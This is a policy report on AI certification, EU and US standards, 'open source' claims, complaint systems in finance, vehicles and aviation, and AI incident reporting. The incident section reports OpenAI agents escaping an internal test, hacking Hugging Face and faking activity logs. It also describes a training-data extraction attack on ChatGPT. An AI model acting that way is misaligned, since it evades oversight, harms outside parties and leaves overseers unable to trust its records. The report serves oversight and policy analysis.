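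A buyer can infer from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that someone at the firm is responsible for AI risks and that the firm has a procedure for dealing with faults, but not that the firm's chatbot is accurate or even covered by the certificate. When Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its certificate in 2024, it listed four covered services, so customers of its other AI services could infer nothing from the certificate.

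Certifying the firm still makes sense because developers update AI models frequently, and test results for last month's version may not apply to this month's. A firm's procedures change more slowly, and they determine whether anyone tests the new version before customers use it.

### The European standards

The AI Act describes its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but gives no figure or test method. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Companies do not have to follow the resulting "harmonised" standards. But the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, systems developed according to it are legally presumed to comply with the Act. Before the citation, the Commission checks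 that the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

The work is badly behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including assigning a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. It gained legal force on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

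EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC say "changes everything" (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), helps companies show that they comply with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, but it sets requirements for how a firm works. The maker of a hiring tool can follow it in full without meeting any shared limit on how often the tool wrongly rejects a good candidate.

Other standards in the series will cover topics such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, shows that the draft went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months late. The standard's listed publication date is 12 January 2027, which would miss the emergency plan's target.

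Delays in preparing standards have already changed the law. The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament. The final amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, sets fixed dates instead, and its text on EUR-Lex cites the delays. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until those dates, a company can follow EN 18286 voluntarily, but no regulator can fine it for failing to meet Article 17.

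Even then, the Act will let providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess for themselves whether their systems comply. A tool can therefore carry the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules, even if no outsider has tested it.

Critics have also questioned who writes the standards. One complainant to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed in November. The committee's makeup matters because its members decide in practice what words such as "accurate" will require.

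### American standards for agents

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its standards agency, NIST, writes voluntary guidance. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. It covers their security, the protocols they use to work with other software, and ways to identify an agent and verify its permissions. A bank, for instance, needs to know whether an agent that requests a transfer is acting for the account holder.

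Companies have moved faster on compatibility. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, and a year later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Developers can easily test whether a product follows the protocol. But a protocol, like a standard electrical plug, only ensures that two things connect, so an agent that uses it correctly may still book the wrong flight.

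A June 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI systems, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Neither the order nor NIST's initiative requires a company to show that its agent does what customers ask.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House announced the change the same day in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order applies to websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not law. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their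 wording and the order does not change which technologies federal law covers.

The order defines Super Intelligence using US federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which closely follows the OECD's 2019 text. The official US meaning of Super Intelligence is therefore broad enough to include a trained spam filter.

Most people in the field don't use "superintelligence" the way the president does. It was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*, and it usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence as one type of AI. Under the president's definition, that proposal would also ban spam filters.

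Federal agencies have mixed the terms "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that described an initiative as about Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein warns that federal wording could diverge from industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

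The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A new definition could change which products federal law covers if Congress adopted it. For now, buyers learn nothing more from the new name than they did from the old one.

### "Open source" AI

The dispute over "open source" matters more to users. In ordinary software, the term means that anyone may use, study, change and share the code. An AI model also depends on its training data and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many companies publish only the weights and call the model open source.

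The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the code, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet the definition. Among other restrictions, their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Meta rejected the definition and kept calling Llama open source. Other critics thought the definition was too lenient because developers can meet it without releasing the training data itself.

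Anyone can read a model's licence and check whether the developer has published the code. It is harder to judge whether a description of the training data would be enough to rebuild the model, since few people could afford to try. The Open Source Initiative has no trademark on "open source", so it can criticise Meta for using the term but cannot stop it. The term does have legal consequences under the AI Act, which exempts providers of many free and open-source models from some documentation duties. A company that wrongly claims the exemption risks a fine for the missing documents.

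### False claims to use AI

US authorities have used older laws against deception to punish false claims about AI, without settling on a definition of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Delphia had falsely told clients that it fed their personal data into a system that predicted which companies would succeed. In April 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

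Other cases concern how well a product works. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC put the figure at 53% for general text, barely better than chance. The settlement required Workado to have evidence for any future accuracy claims.

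Each of the four cases depended on a specific statement that investigators could check. A company that sold the sales-forecasting spreadsheet as "AI-powered" would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would first have to establish what buyers understood the phrase to mean.

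## Complaint systems in finance, aviation and consumer products

Complaints can expose faults that tests before sale missed, but the phrase "complaint system" covers four functions, and a system that performs one of them well may barely attempt the others:

| Function | What happens to the report | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redress for one person | An outsider decides what the firm owes the customer | Evidence from both sides | UK Financial Ombudsman Service |
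| Public warning | Other customers can read it before they choose a firm | The firm's name | US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database |
| Pattern detection | A regulator looks for other reports of the same fault | Many reports with consistent technical detail | US road-safety agency's vehicle complaints |
| Learning inside an industry | Specialists study what went wrong and tell their colleagues | Frank accounts of people's own mistakes | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System |

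Encouraging frank reports can conflict with helping customers compare companies. A pilot will describe a mistake more frankly if nobody can identify the airline, but a borrower comparing lenders needs to know which lender each complaint is about.

### Why a worse product can draw fewer complaints

Several things have to happen before harm turns into a complaint:

complaints = users × harm rate × chance the user notices the harm × chance they trace it to the product × chance they file

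Suppose two companies each sell 100,000 heaters. Heater A has a hot casing that burns people, and heater B leaks a little carbon monoxide, which gives them headaches. The percentages here are invented:

| Step | Heater A | Heater B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Suffer harm | 1%, or 1,000 | 5%, or 5,000 |
| Notice it | 100%, or 1,000 | 60%, or 3,000 |
| Trace it to the heater | 95%, or 950 | 2%, or 60 |
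| File a complaint | 10%, or 95 | 20%, or 12 |

Heater B harms five times as many people but draws about an eighth as many complaints. People who discover its fault are twice as likely to report it, but almost everyone who gets a headache from it blames something else.

Complaint counts work better for comparing similar products with similar faults. The last three factors in the formula are roughly equal for such products, so the one with more complaints per user is probably doing more harm. Changes over time are harder to interpret, because a news story or a simpler complaint form can make people more likely to file even if the product stays the same. The formula also leaves out mistaken and fabricated complaints, which add to the total.

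Some of the best evidence on how much harm goes unreported comes from medicine. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that, in the median study, 94% were never reported to the authorities. For medical devices, US congressional auditors found in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of the problems they experienced to the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to reach the agency than minor ones.

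Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but this works only if someone connects the injury to the device. Surgeons use power morcellators to cut up growths in the womb and remove them through a small incision. If a growth contains an undetected cancer, the device can spread it. The FDA cleared the first morcellator in 1991 and received no report of this harm until December 2013, when one patient's case became news. Until then, patients and doctors had good reason to blame the cancer itself. By September 2016, the FDA had received 285 such reports.

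### Redress from the UK Financial Ombudsman Service

Parliament set up the Financial Ombudsman Service to settle disputes between customers and financial firms out of court. Suppose a bank refuses to refund a customer who lost £2,000 to a scam. She must complain to the bank first. If she is unhappy with its answer, she has six months to go to the ombudsman. Further time limits depend on when the problem occurred and when she learned of it (MoneySavingExpert, 2026).

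The customer fills in a form, free of charge, and the Financial Ombudsman Service asks the bank for its side. MoneySavingExpert notes that companies commonly pay at this point to avoid a full investigation. Otherwise, a case handler assesses the evidence and proposes an outcome. If either side rejects it, an ombudsman makes a final decision based on what is fair and reasonable, which may differ from what a court would decide. The service explains that this decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and that she can withdraw at any earlier stage. For events since April 2019, the service can award up to £455,000.

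Firms have a reason to settle complaints early because the Financial Ombudsman Service charges them a fee whether they win or lose. Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* reports a fee of £650 per case after a firm's first three. A bank that expects to win a dispute over £200 may still save money by paying the customer before the complaint reaches the ombudsman.

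The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,872 new cases in 2025/26, at an average cost of £1,174 each, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). It found for the customer in 30% of the complaints it resolved.

Cases at the Financial Ombudsman Service fell by 30% in a year, but not necessarily because banks had improved. In April 2025 the ombudsman began charging claims companies and other professional representatives, who now pay £250 per case after their first ten. Their share of cases dropped from 50% to 18%. The share of complaints withdrawn or abandoned also fell, from 35% to 18%, according to the ombudsman's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The fee therefore probably deterred many weak claims. A separate drop in disputes over car loan commission accounted for much of the rest of the fall. The ombudsman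 expects the total to rise again, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026).

Deciding one case doesn't help customers who were treated the same way but never complained. A bill before Parliament would require the ombudsman to tell the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), when a case has significant implications for the sector, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet August 2026* (2026). The bill would also introduce a ten-year time limit and tie the "fair and reasonable" test more closely to the FCA's rules.

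The government argues that a few of the ombudsman's decisions have in effect set new minimum standards for firms, which it considers the regulator's job. In the debate, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, a critic objected that firms would win by formally complying with the rules, however unfairly they had treated the customer. The change would make decisions more predictable, but redress would depend more on whether the FCA had foreseen the problem when it wrote its rules.

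### Vehicle complaints and the General Motors ignition switch

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, collects complaints to find defects and does not settle individual disputes. A driver whose engine cuts out on the motorway can report it online or by phone, giving the car's identification number. NHTSA publishes the complaint without the driver's name, and its staff compare it with other complaints, crash records and data that manufacturers must submit.

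If investigators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) see a possible pattern in complaints, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for its records. A more serious concern leads to an engineering analysis, which may include tests on cars and parts. NHTSA can then press for a recall and, if necessary, order one. The manufacturer must offer every owner a free repair, so a few good complaints can help people who never noticed a fault.

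The system failed badly over an ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. A heavy key ring or a bump could turn the switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stopped the engine, made steering harder and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers learned the switch could slip. The recall grew to 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

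The New York Times counted more than 260 complaints from drivers to NHTSA over 11 years about the recalled cars shutting off while moving. In 2007 the head of the NHTSA team that screened for defects proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in the same cars, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM. A panel at the agency saw no clear trend and declined to open an investigation.

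The complaints about stalling engines and those about airbags described the same defect, but NHTSA did not connect them, even though it had a report from a Wisconsin state trooper who had done so after a fatal crash in 2006. People had noticed the harm and filed complaints, but the experts who received them failed to trace the harm to the switch.

In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch without giving it a new part number, which made it harder for later investigators to see why newer cars had fewer problems. NHTSA also had too few people to read complaints, so collecting more of them would have done little good. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2015 that the agency, which could receive hundreds of complaints in a day, had relied on one employee to do the first review of them all.

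### Pilots' confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction as the TWA crew and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then invited pilots to report such mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers and other professionals rather than passengers, so they are incident reports rather than complaints.

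Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends too early, but nothing bad happens. She sends NASA a report of the mistake. Aviation experts read it and may phone her for details. If the chart is confusing, they can alert the FAA. They then remove anything that could identify her or her airline, send back the slip with her name on it, and add the report to a public database. NASA also publishes selected reports in a monthly newsletter for pilots.

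The FAA gives pilots a reason to report their violations to NASA. It will normally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days and has not committed another violation in the past five years. The FAA may still record the violation, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, which suggests that confidentiality and limited immunity encourage people to file. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often a problem happens, because nobody knows how many pilots had the same problem and did not report it. Flying also became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, so the system's contribution is hard to measure.

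### The CFPB's public complaint database

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, forwards consumers' complaints to companies and publishes data about the complaints. If a borrower complains that her mortgage lender has lost a payment, the CFPB sends her complaint to the lender, usually within a day. The lender confirms that she is a customer, and it has 15 days to reply, or up to 60 if it needs more time.

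The CFPB does not decide who is right, and a customer who disagrees with the company has no ombudsman to overrule it. In 2025, companies closed 91% of mortgage complaints with only an explanation and paid the customer in 2%, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit-card customers received money in 12% of cases. A company may reasonably refuse to pay for a baseless complaint, so these figures don't show how many people deserved compensation.

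The public database lists the company, the product, the customer's approximate location and the type of response. From June 2015 it also included the customer's own account, or narrative, if the customer agreed. *National Mortgage Professional's CFPB Makes Nearly 8,000 Consumer Complaints Public (2015)* explains that the CFPB held each narrative until the company published a response or its 60 days to do so ran out.

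### Whether publishing complaints changes what firms do

The CFPB first made the mortgage complaints in its database public in March 2013, which let researchers test whether publishing complaints affects a market. *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2024) studied 118 large banks and 29 million mortgage applications from 2011 to 2015.

Dou and Roh compared the same banks across counties, rather than simply comparing banks with many and few complaints, because unpopular banks might have lost customers anyway. For example, Wells Fargo had many complaints in both McHenry County and Kendall County in Illinois, whereas Bank of America had many only in McHenry. If publishing complaints drove customers away, Bank of America should have lost more customers relative to Wells Fargo in McHenry than in Kendall. This method removes the effects of a bank's national troubles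 and of a weak local housing market.

Applications to a bank fell by 10.5% for each increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in its local complaint rate. The drop first appeared in 2014. It was larger where more people had finished high school and where more lenders competed, and smaller among non-white applicants. Total applications to the large banks did not change, so borrowers seem to have moved from one large bank to another.

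Unverified complaints were also informative. Banks with higher complaint rates in 2013 faced more CFPB enforcement over the next five years and scored worse in Consumer Reports customer surveys.

The evidence that banks treated customers better is weaker. Complaint rates tend to return towards the average after a bad month. Before publication, a bank that was 10 complaints above average in one month would typically be about 4.4 above it in the next, compared with about 3.7 after publication. The improvement came from banks with many complaints. But this part of the study had no comparison group, and new CFPB rules on how companies manage mortgages took effect in January 2014, so publication may not explain all of the improvement.

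The loss of applications also faded by 2016–17. Dou and Roh take this as a sign that banks had dealt with the causes of dissatisfaction. But the 2013 complaints, which they used throughout, may have become too old to influence applicants.

A second study, by Dou, Hung, She and Wang, found that after the CFPB published its complaint database, rival banks approved a larger share of mortgages and opened more branches in places where the large banks had attracted many complaints. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks* describes the researchers' explanation. A rival might normally worry that customers looking for a new bank are bad risks whom their old bank rejected, but complaints about the old bank's poor service suggest a more reassuring reason for switching.

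Both studies cover the first years of the database, and Dou and Roh deliberately did not examine the addition of customers' narratives. Their results support publishing company names and complaint numbers, but provide little evidence of how much value the narratives add.

### A flood of complaints in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Credit reports, which lenders use to judge whether people repay their debts, accounted for 88% of the 2025 total.

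Harm to American consumers probably did not double between 2024 and 2025. In June 2026 the CFPB blamed part of the growth in complaints on credit-repair businesses, social-media influencers and AI tools that can file on someone's behalf. All of these make people more likely to file, and some encourage them to dispute accurate information. The CFPB concluded that it could not rely on the data to represent the market.

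The three main credit-reporting agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a remedy other than money, such as a corrected record, up from 1.3 million the year before. The CFPB cautions that companies had defined this category differently, so some of the increase may not be real.

The Trump administration tried to dismiss nearly all of the CFPB's staff in 2025, and the bureau's acting director issued a stop-work order. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions a reported backlog of 16,000 complaints from that time. By the CFPB's count, companies still gave timely responses to 99.6% of the complaints they received in 2025.

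In February 2026 the CFPB put three pages of notices in front of its complaint form, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The notices tell people to dispute an error with the credit-reporting agency first. Joann Needleman, a lawyer who advises the industry, said in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* that real disputes were getting lost among duplicates. Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) objected that people complaining about other products also see the notices. Both could be right, since notices that deter careless complaints can also deter confused customers with genuine ones.

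### The dispute over unverified complaints

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing narratives and charts in its complaint database. It placed the old narratives in an online reading room and said it would keep collecting complaints and sharing them with other regulators. It did not announce that it would withdraw the remaining data, such as company names and responses.

The CFPB argued that publishing complaint narratives could mislead customers and needlessly damage companies' reputations, because the narratives are one-sided, unverified and unrepresentative, and do not always describe anything illegal. Lenders had argued this for years. AFSA, a trade association for lenders, also stresses in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that complaints are claims that have not been established as fact.

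Scott Pluta led the team that designed the database. In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026), he replies that companies could publish their own side next to each narrative, and that each narrative appeared only after the company had confirmed the writer was a customer. He compares the database with Amazon and Google, which publish reviews without investigating them. He also points out that the database was meant to inform customers, who can learn from accounts of bad treatment even if the treatment was legal.

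Outsiders also used the narratives. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) describes how reporters at ProPublica found wider problems by reading them. NCLC, a consumer-law group, argues in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* that the public has lost data it could use to hold companies to account.

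Pluta's reply on verification is only partly convincing. Confirming that someone is a customer does not confirm their complaint, and readers cannot check an individual account. But Dou and Roh's comparison with later enforcement showed that a collection of unverified complaints can be informative even when some are wrong. The CFPB's stronger argument is that the collection has changed. Most complaints in 2013 were about mortgages, and nobody has shown that the large number of complaints in 2025 predicts misconduct equally well.

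That argument applies at least as much to the numbers the CFPB left in place. Readers can often recognise copied text in a set of narratives, but in a count each copy looks like a separate unhappy customer. Removing the narratives protects companies from lurid accusations but makes the remaining data harder to interpret.

NASA publishes pilots' unverified accounts without the same dispute because it removes the airlines' names. The CFPB could not remove lenders' names and still warn customers about particular lenders, but it could give more context. According to MBA NewsLink, it promised to do so in 2019, when its director at the time decided to keep publishing complaints after receiving nearly 26,000 comments. The most useful context is a company's size. NerdWallet, a website that compares financial products, has rated mortgage lenders partly on their CFPB complaints relative to the number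 of loans they made, so a large lender does not look worse just because it has more customers.

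## Complaint and incident reporting for AI products

A British bank customer who cannot settle a dispute with the bank can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay. AI products have no equivalent service. Someone harmed by a chatbot can complain in several ways, but most deal with the product or the company and offer little to the person who complains.

| Route | What the person can get | What it can do about the product | Status in December 2026 |
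|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own channel | A reply or refund, if the developer agrees | Change it directly | Mostly voluntary |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No ruling on their case | Investigate and sue over deception | Available |
| State attorney general | Sometimes mediation | Sue for penalties and court orders | Available |
| Private lawsuit | Damages | Put pressure on the developer | Available |
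| EU complaint (AI Act, Article 85) | No promised remedy | Investigate, order corrections or fine | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | Reasons for a decision | Nothing directly | Little use before December 2027 |

### Complaining to developers and American authorities

The developer is the obvious first place to take a complaint, because it may still have the conversation and only it can change the model. But it has no general duty to investigate the complaint or tell anyone else about it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but it sets no deadline for a reply (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

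The FTC accepts reports from the public and stores them in a database that other law-enforcement agencies can search, but it does not resolve individual cases. WIRED asked the FTC for every complaint that mentioned ChatGPT and reported in October 2025 that there had been 200 in almost three years. Many were about ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but several people said the chatbot had fed delusions or paranoia. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by then, so the number of complaints is a very poor measure of how often it harms people.

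State attorneys general also take consumer complaints, and in 2026 they became the most active enforcers against chatbot companies. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. The state's central claim, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. Eleven days later, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 42 states jointly subpoenaed OpenAI for records on health data, the treatment of minors and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to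 hear.

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa accused ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. The states also argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In the terms used for automation, they accuse the company of deliberately creating overtrust. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and would keep improving them, and that rules should cover the whole industry.

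No court has decided whether these allegations are true, but the remedies could be large. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits and a court order to change OpenAI's conduct (PPC Land, 2026). Meta set a precedent for changing products this way in August 2026, when it agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that covered claims by nearly every state.

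A state lawsuit can do far more about a product than a complaint can, but an attorney general has to choose to sue, and the case may take years. The suit also targets what the company told the public, so a single wrong answer from the product may matter only as evidence. People who want compensation for their own injuries usually have to file a private suit. Dozens of people have sued OpenAI, including a Florida man who says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

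### Rights under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant doesn't have to be the person harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

The right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026, but users still have few legal grounds to do so. They can, for example, report a chatbot that hides that it is a machine, because the Act forbids that. Bad advice alone is not necessarily a violation. Most duties that would make errors a legal matter apply to high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them until at least December 2027.

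Article 86 covers decisions about a person that rely on certain high-risk systems. If a bank uses an AI credit score to refuse someone a loan, the applicant can ask the bank what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so the right will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

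EU data-protection law partly fills this gap. A mobile-phone company had turned down an Austrian customer after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result. Giving her only the formula would not have been enough. Neither right helps someone who followed a chatbot's medical advice, because no bank, employer or public office made a decision about them.

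### Incidents that developers must report

Because complaint systems depend on users to report problems, lawmakers have also begun to require incident reports from developers, and researchers collect cases from the news.

| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who sees it | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority | Duties for these systems start in December 2027 |
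| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Provider | The same kinds of harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish a total |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; the public may | A "critical safety incident" | State emergency office, which may share it within government | First summary not due before January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | State AI office | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
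| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm | Everyone | More than 1,000 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Coverage of a harm or hazard | Everyone | Thousands of incidents and hazards |

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so it could cover a patient who follows a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. Providers of high-risk systems will normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 if someone died and 2 if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets similar deadlines.

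California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
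- the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot giving 1,000 people the wrong dose of a medicine would not qualify.

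Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can report through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. All reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summary will combine them and leave out names.

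An early case for SB 53 came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which resembles the law's fourth category, but nobody had died or been injured. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it had given access.

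In its later lawsuit over the attack, California notes that OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has fewer incidents to report.

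New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's definition but gives companies only 72 hours to report. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are also exempt from public-records law. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the Act. The attorney general also invites staff at AI companies to report unsafe practices anonymously. Employees may know about a failure that users never see and that their employer would rather not report.

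Confidentiality can make companies more frank, as it does for pilots who write to NASA, but NASA still publishes what happened. The public will learn from California's summary how many incidents there were and perhaps what kind. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. This would help officials connect related incidents, which NHTSA failed to do with the General Motors ignition switch, but only if companies file reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

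### Public databases and reports of flaws

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is public. Anyone can submit a case in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors check submissions and group reports of the same event. Most entries rely on news stories. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage worldwide.

Both are useful for finding examples. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic tool can look up how similar tools have failed. But neither can show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because journalists favour new and dramatic failures and are unlikely to report the hundredth case of the same bad advice. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting format with 29 pieces of information about each incident, which would make cases from different countries easier to compare.

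Incident databases record harm, but a researcher may find a fault before it hurts anyone. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that this kind of reporting should not depend on researchers' goodwill and contacts. Software companies have long had procedures for accepting reports of security holes, and many pay the people who report them. Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to do the same for a wider range of flaws, including safety problems that are not security holes. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a central body that passes each report to every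 developer it may affect. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

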